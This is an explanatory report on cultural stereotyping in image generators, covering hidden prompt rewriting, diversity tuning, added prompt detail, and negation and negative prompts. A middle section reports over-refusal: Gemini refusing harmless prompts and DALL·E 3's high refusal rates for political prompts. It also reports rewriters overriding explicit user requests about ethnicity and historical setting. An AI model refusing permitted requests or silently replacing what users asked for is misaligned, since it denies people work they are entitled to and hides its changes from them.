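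A stereotyped rewrite and a stereotyped picture could have a common cause, since the rewriting model and the image model learned from similar material. To test whether the rewrite itself affects the picture, the team gave two image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites of them, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model described every picture, and the team counted words in the descriptions. They used only English prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India, because the language of a prompt can also affect the picture.

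The following table shows some of the largest changes, as shares of the descriptions that contained each word.

| Word in the description | Country and image model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Union" (as in Union Jack) | UK, Flux | 12% | 40% |
| "Rain" | UK, Flux | 0% | 9% |
| "Desert" | Australia, Flux | 0% | 14% |
| "Suburban" | US, Flux | 2% | 13% |
| "Kurta" | India, Flux | 8% | 17% |
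| "Unpaved" | India, SDXL | 7% | 0% |

The original prompts already named the country, and about one in eight Flux pictures for the UK contained a Union Jack. The rewriter more than tripled that share. Markedness rose significantly for all four countries in Flux and for three in SDXL.

Flattening rose too, from an average of 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux and from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL. The direction is probably right, but the sizes are hard to interpret. The UK's score in Flux is 1.29, and an average of two shares can't exceed 1, so the team must have calculated these scores differently from the formula above.

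India was the partial exception. Markedness in SDXL barely changed (from 0.775 to 0.780), because the image models already produced markers such as bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. The rewriter mostly added different ones, including marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. "Barefoot" and "unpaved" were distinctive of SDXL's pictures of India only with the original prompts, so the rewriter seems to have replaced an image of poverty with one of festivals and monuments, which some users would consider an improvement.

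This is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotypes, because the same image model produced both sets of pictures. It is weaker evidence of how much stereotyping comes from rewriting. In the three commercial systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the rewrites. The rest may have come from the image models, or from the model that described the pictures. The previous section also described many stereotypes in pictures from models with no rewriter.

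The causal test covers few of the places with the highest flattening scores. The researchers partly addressed this with an extra test on Switzerland, using prompts in German, French and Italian. They compared translated prompts, English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and rewrites of those English prompts. The rewrites added lederhosen and fondue, while the differences between languages involved less obviously cultural words, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This suggests that rewriting has its own effect outside English-speaking countries, but the team did not remove cases where the image model had failed to parse the translated prompt.

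The whole audit has other limits. Its three systems come from only two companies. It covers only one place in sub-Saharan Africa (Cameroon), one in Latin America (Mexico), and none in Southeast or Central Asia. The researchers judged which words were stereotypes and did not ask people from each place to rate the results. They also chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to do GPT-Image's rewriting, and a larger one might do better. The prompts are very short, which leaves the rewriter a lot to fill in. A user who describes a Finnish lawyer's office in detail might get less snow, but the audit can't show how much less.

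The audit also recorded refusals, and nearly all of DALL·E 3's were for political prompts. Its refusal rate for these prompts was 72% for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine (in Ukrainian) and 50% for Russia, compared with under 17% for the English-speaking places. GPT-Image's refusal rate was at most 20% in any topic, with no large differences between places, and Imagen produced an image for every prompt. The scores above exclude prompts that never produced an image.

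### When added diversity overrides the request

Developers also use rewriting to counter defaults. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a system-level technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving race or gender. In the company's tests, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique applied. A year later, the people DALL·E 3 generated in early tests were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe more varied people.

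*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described instructions extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023 that told it to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule had disappeared by January 2024. But DALL·E 3's rewriter behaved similarly in WORLDVIEW's data from January 2025, where it turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children.

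Such families exist, but most users who type "a family" probably don't have this one in mind, and no country's population looks like this on average. OpenAI acknowledged that its choices might not match the population of "every, or even any" culture or region. It also admitted that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

The best-known failure was in Google's Gemini app, which began generating pictures of people in February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to generate white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks later.

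In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong with the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want variety. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get an accurate picture.

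Gemini may well have been a case of hidden rewriting, as people often say, but Raghavan refers only to "tuning", which could mean changes to the rewriter, the image model or both. Whichever it was, the pictures did not reliably show the ethnicity or historical setting that the user had asked for.

Both companies have since changed their approach. By August 2025 the Gemini app had a new image model and was generating images of people again, as the sample pictures in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025) show. OpenAI's March 2025 system card, as Popular AI summarises it, said its image generator should follow explicit preferences about who appears. For historical scenes, OpenAI now advises users to name the place and date, then check the clothing and surroundings for accuracy.

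It is unclear whether the problem has gone away. Popular AI cites a user of Adobe's Firefly generator who complained in September 2025 of unwanted ethnic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions, but one complaint is little evidence of how often this happens. However, a newer Google generator drew the white volunteers described in the previous section in late 2025, which suggests that any remaining diversity adjustment does not apply to every prompt that leaves race open.

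### Whether rewriting helps

The best argument for rewriting is that most people write short prompts, which leave a lot to the image model's defaults. DALL·E 3 defaulted to white, young and female people and a generally Western point of view, and it could produce nearly the same picture every time. A rewriter can vary the details from one attempt to the next.

Rewriting can also keep one person's description from affecting how another person looks. OpenAI describes a prompt for a concert with a female violinist and a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the same did not happen with "African". Describing each person separately should help prevent this, and perhaps also cases like Midjourney applying "Black African" to both the doctors and the children.

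OpenAI's internal tests suggest that extra rewriting does what the developer wants. Tuned instructions raised the system's score from 60.8 to 64.0 on a measure of how closely it followed OpenAI's guidelines for describing people, and a second rewrite by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, partly for speed. But the score measures agreement with OpenAI's preferences, which may differ from the user's.

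The argument against rewriting is strongest when the user has already decided what the picture should show. Popular AI cites an experiment in which people tried to reproduce a specific picture, and automatic rewriting erased 58% of the gain from using a better image model. Rewriting also makes workarounds harder to learn. A user who deletes "traditional" from a prompt and still gets a chalet can't tell whether the word made no difference or the rewriter put the chalet back.

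The two failures in this section can come from the same system. DALL·E 3's rewriter gave "a family" five different ancestries when the user named no place, but it also added the pyramids to a picture of a runner when the user mentioned Egypt. Added variety is easiest to justify when the user has left the culture open. When the user has specified Egypt, it would help to vary the setting within Egypt, such as by showing a gym in Alexandria or a school football pitch.

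## Naming a culture and adding detail

A user who gets the wrong culture, or a clichéd version of the right one, usually adds detail to the prompt. They name the country, then perhaps the region, the weather, the clothes and facial expressions. De Groote and Riccio watched ten artists do this, and in several cases the added detail fixed one problem but seemed to cause another.

### Ten artists with a picture in mind

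The six women and four men had seven nationalities between them and worked in fields such as film, design, games and creative writing. Before using the generator, each filled in a questionnaire. They chose a scene or identity that they expected AI to misrepresent, stereotype or censor, which made failures likely from the start. They then described their ideal image of it and predicted what they would get instead.

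The artists then used Stable Diffusion 3 through a free website, thinking aloud while a researcher took notes. Each prompt produced a new picture that kept nothing from the one before. The artists stopped when they were satisfied, ran out of ideas, or reached ten images, and a short interview followed.

### Detail that rules out the cliché

P03, an Italian who works in film, wanted a southern Italian landscape. He knew from experience that such requests tend to produce Tuscany, which is in central Italy. A short prompt about a boy from the south walking around his small town with friends produced the stereotype. He avoided it with a longer prompt that described a humid late afternoon in summer, a few houses, mountains on the horizon and wind farms "all around the place".

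Adding detail helps because it leaves less for the default to fill in, but some details help far more than others. Suppose a plain request produces Tuscan-looking pictures 9 times as often as southern ones (an invented figure). Mentioning a sunset doesn't change those odds, because a sunset suits both. But if wind farms are 30 times as likely to appear in a description of a southern picture as of a Tuscan one, mentioning them changes the odds to 9 to 30, and the user gets a southern picture about 77% of the time. The wind farms probably helped P03 more than the rest of the description did.

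That is only a guess, because P03's two prompts also have different subjects, one a group of boys in a town and the other countryside. To find out what the wind farms contributed, he would have needed to rerun the long prompt without them.

P04, an Italian in the games industry, started with "A female AI research expert" and kept getting attractive young white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. She then wrote a fuller prompt for a neutral-looking Japanese researcher in casual clothes, typing at a messy desk in an open-plan office. This got her away from the white default, but she had to choose a particular alternative to it, even though she had set out to depict a female AI researcher and not specifically a Japanese one.

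### One thread, prompt by prompt

P09, an Argentinian artist, wanted a picture of a gay man who was neither undressed nor muscular. De Groote and Riccio reproduce five of his prompts.

| What the prompt said about "a gay man" | Result |
|---|---|
| Twenty-five years old, "City life-style" | Undressed and muscular |
| Twenty-five to thirty; "Consider the whole world", "Consider other body types" | Still nude or sexualised |
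| Not from Europe; varied ethnicities and body types "according to world population" | Still nude or sexualised |
| "fully clothed without a healthy body", from Ecuador, over thirty-five | Still nude or sexualised |
| Feminine, "fully clothed in winter from Japan, in the mountains", not muscular, over thirty-five | Clothed and not sexualised |

He also tried a man walking down the street, on the assumption that people outdoors wear clothes, and got shirtless, muscular men.

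"Consider the whole world" may have failed because it suits an assistant that can plan a set of pictures. Image models learn mostly from captions that describe one picture, and no single man can have all the body types of the world's population. "Fully clothed" may have failed because people rarely mention that someone in a photograph is clothed, since that is normal, which would leave the phrase only weakly linked to ordinary clothes.

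De Groote and Riccio credit the mountains for the final success. But the last prompt also added winter, Japan and "feminine", and winter alone could explain the clothes. P09 could have tested this by removing one element at a time, though the ten-image limit left little room for it. He also gave up part of what he had asked for, since the thread began with a young man in a city and ended with an older man on a Japanese mountain.

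### What the name, the category and the country each add

*CuRe* separates the effects of different words more systematically. Its prompts add a category or a country to an artefact's name. The benchmark covers 300 artefacts from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings, artworks, celebrations and famous people.

The images generated for banku, a Ghanaian food that the benchmark classifies as a dumpling, changed with the detail in the prompt. The name alone produced a picture of a bank, and adding Ghana produced a man. An image resembling food appeared only when the prompt also said that banku was a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater objected that it looked like a generic dumpling.

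Other names failed in similar ways. Pabellón criollo is a Venezuelan dish, but "pabellón" also means pavilion, and the model drew a building. One Venezuelan rater suggested telling the model that the subject was food. "Hardangerbunad", a Norwegian folk costume, produced mountains and a fjord but no costume. The model seems to have recognized the country from the name but not the object, so adding "from Norway" would presumably not have helped, while "a type of traditional clothing" might have.

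To measure the effect of adding the category, the researchers compared each picture with pictures of the category in general, such as 80 images made from "an image of a dumpling":

change score = 0.5 + similarity(name and category) − similarity(name alone)

Each similarity is a cosine, as in the markedness score, and 0.5 means the category made no difference. With the name alone, the similarity to a generic dumpling was 0.83 for pierogi, the Polish dumplings, and 0.49 for banku, so there was much less room for improvement with pierogi.

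With one of the image-comparison networks, the average change score was 0.56 or 0.57 for each of the five systems tested, so the category usually changed the picture only slightly. Scores differed widely between countries. Averaged separately over four systems and three comparison networks, the score was 0.51 for artefacts from the United States and 0.52 for India, but 0.63 for Tunisia and 0.67 for Puerto Rico. Some countries have very few artefacts, so their figures are rough.

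Adding the country as well as the category left these scores almost unchanged (0.51 for the United States, 0.63 for Tunisia and 0.65 for Puerto Rico). Naming the country may still help, because the score measures likeness to a generic dumpling, and an effective country name might well make the picture less generic. A picture of banku would likewise score high for looking like the generic dumpling that disappointed the Ghanaian rater. The researchers count a high score as a bad sign, because it suggests that the model did not know the artefact from its name.

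People from each country also judged the pictures, but they rated how likely a picture was to show the right artefact only for prompts that gave the name alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "slightly likely" and 3 "somewhat likely", the average was 2.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 2.3 for Flux.1 [dev] and 2.2 for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The name alone was therefore often not enough, and newer models were only a little better.

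In Stable Diffusion 3.5, pictures of artefacts with low ratings tended to change more when the prompt gave the category (a rank correlation of −0.32). This modest link suggests a useful check. If adding "a type of dumpling" transforms the picture, the model probably had not learned the name, and the new picture is likely to show a generic dumpling rather than the one named.

The public training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 offers a partial explanation. The researchers counted how often each artefact's name appeared in the captions. Foods named more often got clearly better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.59). The correlation was weaker for celebrations (0.40) and clothing and jewellery (0.34), and close to zero for architecture (0.10) and art (0.04), perhaps because many of those names hardly occur in the captions.

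### Where more words stop helping

A longer prompt can describe an unfamiliar object only in terms of things the model can draw, as with the racing boat from Kerala. *CuRe* includes a DALL·E 3 prompt for an amphora of Hermonax, a Greek vase painter, with its category and country stated. The pictures lacked the details specific to that pottery.

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reports similar limits from online workshops with 34 people, many of them experts in culture or AI. Small groups used Google's Gemini app to generate a picture from a generic prompt, then added cultural elements to the prompt. "Standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, while a breakfast from north-east India took several attempts. One example discussed was canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a model might replace with chapati or Ethiopian injera. Participants thought the system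 should instead tell the user that it could not make the picture.

One participant from Myanmar tried to get pictures of Rohingya culture on "almost every AI platform", but the faces and objects were wrong even with an accurate description.

A model can also depict every element in a prompt and still combine them wrongly. P00, a Pakistani filmmaker in the ten-artist study, asked for a single figure on a dune, looking up and holding a camel's reins. One picture showed the camel's head in the person's hands. P00 saw this as more than a technical glitch because it could remind religious viewers of the battle of Karbala and offend them. He had already specified where the person, the camel and the reins should be, so it's hard to see what further detail would have prevented the mistake.

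Long prompts create more opportunities for this kind of failure and for omissions. In Dutoit and Caramiaux's sessions, shorter prompts brought back details that longer ones had lost. Describing what keeps going wrong may work better than describing everything more fully. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) compares ordinary prompt expansion, which adds detail without checking which parts are difficult, with an automated method that revises the prompt according to failures that recur across several pictures. The revised prompts produced pictures that followed the original requests more closely. For example, one test prompt asks for a farm with a barn that shelters no sheep, and describing the barn in more detail would not help keep sheep out of it.

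Although the test prompts are not about culture, a user could use the same method by generating several pictures before changing the prompt. If cypress trees appear in three out of four southern Italian landscapes, the prompt needs to address them, but if they appear in only one, it may be chance.

Adding detail also makes retries less useful. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that pictures from the same prompt become markedly less varied as the prompt grows more complex, even though they still follow it. So if a long prompt produces a stereotype, retrying with a new seed is less likely to remove it than it would be with a short prompt, and the user may have to change the words.

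### Secondary stereotypes

A secondary stereotype is one that appears when the user corrects the first. The clearest example in the ten-artist study is P04's image of a researcher. When the prompt gave no nationality, the researcher's office was bright. When P04 added "Japanese" and kept the structure of the prompt, it looked dark outside the office. P04 connected the darkness with the stereotype that Japanese people work too much. Another of P04's prompts for a Japanese researcher ends with "sunny day", which may have been meant to bring back the light.

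Such side effects are to be expected from how prompts work. The user means "Japanese" to describe the woman, but the word affects the whole picture, including the furniture and the time of day. If pictures captioned with "Japanese" and "office" often show people working late, the word will make a dark window more likely. The spread of "Black African" from the doctors to the children in Alenichev's pictures may have had a similar cause.

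P07, an Italian designer, tested this more deliberately. Her prompt described a woman in her thirties serving espresso in the nineteenth-century café she owned in Turin. The woman wore glasses, a baseball hat and a hoodie, and looked tired after a long shift. P07 then varied who the woman was. The blonde owners were often smiling, polished and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American owners were unsmiling and concentrated on their work. P07 concluded that the model glamorised white women and associated the others with labour.

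She may be right, but the prompt specified a tired woman, so the Gambian and Latin American owners matched it better than the blonde ones did. The stereotype, if there is one, may lie mainly in the smiling blonde, and using "Gambian" may have removed that stereotype more than it introduced a new one. A prompt that didn't specify the owner's mood would be a fairer test, because any difference in expression would then come from the words describing who she was. The comparison also mixes hair colour with nationality, and hair colour may bring its own associations from advertising.

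In the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, one sequence of prompts asked first for children engaging with technology, then for African children, and finally for African children in a Congolese village. The first picture showed a varied group in what looked like a museum. Pictures of African children in this exercise tended to show schools.

Participants disagreed about the last picture. One from South Africa said that it "reflects day-to-day socio-economic realities in rural Africa". Another, from the UK, found the children "very regimented" compared with the informal museum scene, and was reminded of pictures from aid organisations. The user had asked for a village, so the rural setting was correct. The UK participant objected to how the children were arranged, which the prompt had not mentioned. Users prompt Gemini in a conversation, so the earlier pictures may have influenced the later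 ones.

A later part of the same study provides stronger evidence that naming a place can add unwanted stereotypes. The researchers generated 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts in eight countries, and people from each country rated them. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. Pictures of a birthday party in Ireland included shamrocks, flags and leprechaun hats, as if the party had an Irish theme. Requests for Kampala, the capital of Uganda, produced rural scenes and poor people. Naming a more precise place doesn't help if the model depicts the whole country as rural.

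Whether these additions do harm depends partly on the viewer. The Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none of them demeaning, because they resembled the idealised image that the country promotes to tourists. The Ugandan raters called 60% of theirs demeaning and worried that the pictures would put tourists off. Each country had only about three raters, so other raters could easily have produced different percentages.

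### Separating a stereotype from chance

P04's dark office may have nothing to do with Japan. She changed the prompt, but the seed, which sets the starting noise, changed as well, and the noise can affect the light. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested the effect of seeds by running 22,512 prompts with 1,024 seeds each on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. Some seeds consistently produced grey pictures, and others produced large areas of white sky, whatever the prompt. Seeds also affected the size and position of objects. More than 99.9% of the time, a classifier could tell which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a picture. P04 used a different model, but there is little reason to think seeds didn't affect its pictures too.

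If one in five office pictures comes out dark regardless of nationality, the first picture with "Japanese" in the prompt has a 20% chance of being dark by luck alone. The user may also notice other features, such as a stern face, a cramped desk or a grey suit. If ten independent features each have a 20% chance of looking unusual, 89% of pictures will have at least one that does. People who expect stereotypes, as these artists did, will often find something that fits.

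A controlled comparison would change one word in the prompt and keep everything else the same, including the seeds. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* used the same seed for both prompts in each pair to isolate the effect of meaning, and tried ten seeds per pair.

For P04's office, the test would also need far more pictures. If adding "Japanese" to the prompt raised the share of dark offices from 20% to 50%, about 40 pictures per prompt would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with a standard unpaired statistical test. The tester should decide in advance to count dark offices, and whoever counts them should see only the windows, so that the woman's appearance can't influence the result. The test should also include other nationalities. If "Italian" and "Brazilian" darkened the office just as much, a stereotype about Japanese working hours could not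 explain the effect.

Nobody seems to have run that test on P04's office, but Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, did something similar for 26 occupations. They varied one characteristic in the prompt at a time, such as ethnicity or clothing, and generated 48 pictures for each version. A vision-language model then recorded other characteristics of the people and their surroundings, including gender, age, emotion and environment. The score for the effect of changing x on another characteristic y is

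IS(x, y) = bias in y before − bias in y after

where 0 means an even mix of the possible values and 1 means that every picture has the same one. A negative score means that varying x made y more lopsided. If 60% of the people were men before the change and 80% after it, the bias in gender would go from 0.2 to 0.6, and the score would be −0.4.

The team found that score when they varied the ethnicity of athletes, where South Asian athletes were mostly men. Side effects can also be welcome. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, putting librarians in informal clothes made them look happier and gave a more even mix of emotions (a score of 0.31). In a pilot study on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team used an existing method to reduce one bias at a time, and other biases got worse in over 29% of cases.

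These results make the general idea of secondary stereotypes much more credible than the artists' pictures alone could, but they do not settle which of the artists' interpretations were correct. Any uneven mix counts as bias in the score, so it can show that naming an ethnicity changes something else in the picture, but not whether people from that group would recognise the change as a stereotype. Testing whether the dark office is a stereotype would require Japanese raters as well as more pictures.

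## Avoiding words and forbidding features

Sometimes the word that names a culture brings unwanted features with it. Users can replace the word, or keep it and forbid those features. Artists in the study by de Groote and Riccio tried both.

### Replacing a trigger word

P01, a Singaporean artist, asked for "A realistic Japanese girl in a kimono" and got an anime-style picture. She concluded that "kimono" was a trigger word, a word that brings in an unwanted style or stereotype. She changed the prompt to "A girl in Japanese traditional ethnic costume", and the anime style disappeared, but the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese to her.

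The new phrase is vaguer, which probably explains both results. "Kimono" names one kind of garment, and the model may have learned it partly from anime. "Traditional ethnic costume" has no such link to anime, but it could describe clothes from almost anywhere, so it does little to make the picture look Japanese. P01 also moved the word "Japanese" from the girl to the costume, so a Vietnamese girl in Japanese dress would match the second prompt.

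"Kimono" may not have been the trigger, because the second prompt also dropped "realistic". People often call drawings realistic but rarely say it of photographs, so that word may have made an illustration more likely. P01 could have checked by running "a photograph of a Japanese girl in a kimono".

A user can also avoid a word without becoming vaguer by describing what the thing looks like. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, gives an example of a long prompt that describes the visible details of a ballet scene instead of relying on the name "Swan Lake". For P01, that might mean describing a wrapped silk robe with wide sleeves and a broad sash. The risk is that the result will be a generic robe, much as describing banku as a dumpling produced a generic dumpling.

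Users can replace a word most easily when another phrase describes the same thing. P08, a Dutch artist who works in creative technology, got nudity and "magazine-style" bodies from "Two gay males kissing", while straight couples were clothed. "Two men kissing" describes the same scene without the word "gay", though de Groote and Riccio do not report whether he tried it. When P05, a visual artist from New Zealand, generated pictures of a Maori woman, the word "Maori" sometimes led to bare shoulders and very little clothing, but no synonym would keep the woman's identity.

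### What the artists tried to forbid

Five of the ten artists used negative constraints, which are instructions about what must not appear. P04 added "No glasses", "No white person" and "No pretty face" to her request for an AI researcher, and all three failed. P09 tried "Not White", "Non muscular" and "Does not go to the gym", but the man stayed muscular until the last prompt in the thread, which also changed the setting. (A gym habit is hard to show in a portrait, let alone its absence.)

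P07 forbade smiling and aprons in her café picture, P02 forbade wounds in a picture of someone with mental health problems, and P00 asked for a face that wasn't visible. De Groote and Riccio do not report how well these instructions worked.

The artists could write a constraint in the prompt itself or in a separate negative-prompt field, which works very differently. The study doesn't record which they used each time, so it can't show which method failed.

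### Why "no glasses" can produce glasses

*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) reports that the prompt "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" often produces a scientist with glasses, sometimes more often than the prompt "a scientist" does. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* similarly warns against asking for a street "with no people", because the model may treat "people" as something to include.

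The text encoder is part of the cause. Many image generators use CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions, and captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negations in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned pictures. Many of those negations had nothing to do with the picture, such as "will NOT fail with this technique" in a caption for a plate of ribs.

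The researchers then gave CLIP photographs of faces and had it choose between two descriptions, such as a person wearing glasses and a person not wearing glasses. Averaged over 40 features, it chose correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model picks the right label out of 1,000 for an ordinary object 73.4% of the time. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a test with 79,000 examples, that models which link pictures and text often do no better than chance on negated captions.

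If the encoder gives "no" almost no weight, "no glasses" is close to "glasses". The prompt then fits pictures with glasses better than pictures without them, and guidance pushes the result towards glasses.

A better encoder should therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues retrained CLIP on captions that correctly describe what is absent, and put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing anything else. The share of pictures that showed the subject and left out the forbidden feature rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found almost no gain (14.5% to 14.9%). This test is harder, since many of its prompts combine several requirements, and the two versions ran at different guidance strengths. Still, an encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" only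 helps if the rest of the model can use that difference.

### Models that use a language model to read the prompt

The problem with negation persists in newer generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, even though their text encoders are language models, which handle "not" far better than CLIP does.

Elfatairy and colleagues wrote 4,800 prompts and ran them on eleven model configurations, with four pictures per prompt. The simplest prompts come in pairs, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". A picture passes only if it shows a cup, so a model can't pass by leaving the cup out. The table gives the pass rates for prompts with a single requirement.

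| Model | Requirement stated positively | Requirement negated |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better than FLUX.2-klein on the negated prompts, although it is years older and much worse at drawing what the prompt asks for. A likely reason is that it responds only weakly to the prompt's wording, so it often leaves out the forbidden feature by chance.

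The pass rate for colour fell the most, from 85.0% to 31.3%. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a model that ignored the phrase "non-red" should usually draw a cup of some other colour and pass. The low pass rate suggests that mentioning red makes a red cup more likely. A control prompt with no colour in it would have settled the question, but the researchers did not run one. In 41.5% of the failed requirements across the whole test, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

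Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, included commercial systems as well. They compared a picture from a prompt that asks for something with a picture from a prompt that rules it out. Automatic detectors rated how clearly the thing appeared in each, from 0 to 1, and the score is the difference:

negation score = presence when requested − presence when forbidden

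A perfect model would score 1. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) scored about 0.09, and Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

These scores are useful for ranking models, but they probably understate how often a prohibition works. Human judges found the forbidden thing clearly suppressed in 8.2% of cases for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, compared with 1.0% for the detectors. The judges still saw the forbidden thing in 87.3% of the pictures that should have lacked it.

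Almost no model drew something only when the prompt forbade it. This is compatible with Guo and Du's remark about the scientist because the comparisons differ. Gautam and colleagues compared "no glasses" with a request for glasses, while Guo and Du compared it with a prompt that doesn't mention glasses. A user deciding whether to add "no glasses" needs Guo and Du's comparison, but they give no figures for it.

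Commercial systems did better in Guo and Du's own test, which asks for objects without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o left the part out 70.5% of the time and Nano Banana 49.8%, compared with 10% for Qwen-Image when the prompt contained the negation. In some commercial products, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, and may turn "no glasses" into a description of a bare face. None of these tests can show whether this rewriting explains the gap.

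OpenAI tells users of GPT-Image-2.6 to list exclusions such as unwanted text, logos or watermarks, but Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* recommends describing what the image should contain instead. It suggests replacing "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic", which still contains a "no".

### How a negative-prompt field works

A negative-prompt field avoids the problem of interpreting "no", because the user types only the unwanted thing. Ordinary classifier-free guidance compares the noise estimate for the prompt with an estimate for an empty prompt. Users found that they could replace the empty prompt with a description of what they didn't want:

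estimate used = estimate with negative prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate with negative prompt)

The picture then moves towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. If the estimates were exact, this would amount to

guided probability of the image ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w ÷ p(negative prompt | image)^(w − 1)

An image becomes less likely the better it fits the negative prompt. At w = 1 the last term disappears, so the negative prompt has no effect without extra guidance.

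With the invented numbers for the Italian living room, guidance at w = 2 made the postcard villa almost certain. Suppose the user now enters "arches, terracotta" as the negative prompt.

| Kind of room | Share with no negative prompt | How well "arches, terracotta" fits it | Share with the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary room that could be anywhere | 0.4% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Postcard villa with arches and terracotta | 96% | 0.50 | 45% |
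| Ordinary flat in an Italian city | 4% | 0.02 | 45% |

When a negative prompt excludes arches, pictures of ordinary flats go from rare to fairly common. Rooms that could be anywhere also return, because they have no arches either. The negative prompt steers pictures away from the cliché, but other defaults can replace it.

The field should therefore contain "glasses", not "no glasses". Writing "no glasses" may do little harm if the encoder barely responds to "no", but if it correctly processes the word, the picture would move away from bare faces and towards glasses.

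A negative prompt can also fail because it takes effect too late. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, followed Stable Diffusion 2 through its 30 steps and recorded which part of the picture each word affected. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt, it affected a woman's face within the first four steps. In the negative prompt, it didn't affect the face until the eighth, because the model had to form a face before it could remove glasses from it. If the object is nearly complete before the negative prompt takes effect, it stays in the picture.

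A negative prompt applied too early can add the feature it is meant to exclude. In one experiment, using "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps produced glasses in a picture that otherwise had none. Applying the negative prompt in the middle of the process worked better and kept more of the background, but users can't choose the steps in an ordinary text field.

### What the field can and cannot remove

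The negative prompt field works best on visible things with common names. In Google Cloud's example, adding "pepperoni" to the negative prompt produced a pizza without it. P07's apron and the lederhosen that rewriters add to Swiss scenes would also be good candidates.

Essential parts are harder to remove. In Guo and Du's test, the negative prompt field kept out the unwanted part 30% of the time in a model that takes 28 steps. With Qwen-Image it succeeded only 19% of the time, though that was almost twice the rate for a negation in the prompt. Their own method, which cancels the unwanted concept most strongly where the picture resembles it, succeeded 42% to 55% of the time. It can also remove a named style, but when they used it to keep Van Gogh's style out of a picture of a starry night, the town disappeared too.

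The negative prompt field is less suited to a default with no single name. Few people would caption an ordinary sofa or office as "Western", so a negative prompt of "Western" may have little effect on those images and mostly remove imagery of the American West, such as cowboys. "Stereotype" has the same problem. The user could list the parts of the default instead, such as a pale sofa and a wooden floor, but the next most likely sofa may be just as Western. P04's "white person" probably falls in between, since captions only sometimes mention that a person is white.

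Many models have no negative prompt field. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* confirms that FLUX.2 has none, and FLUX 3 Image has none either. Models compressed to generate images in a few steps usually run without the guidance that the field depends on. When Guo and Du forced guidance on one of these models, with "lake" as the negative prompt for a Canadian winter scene, the lake stayed and the trees became garish.

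### Describing what should be there instead

Black Forest Labs advises users to describe what they would see in place of the unwanted thing. "A portrait with no glasses" becomes "a portrait showing clear, unobstructed eyes". This avoids the word "glasses" and gives the model something to draw.

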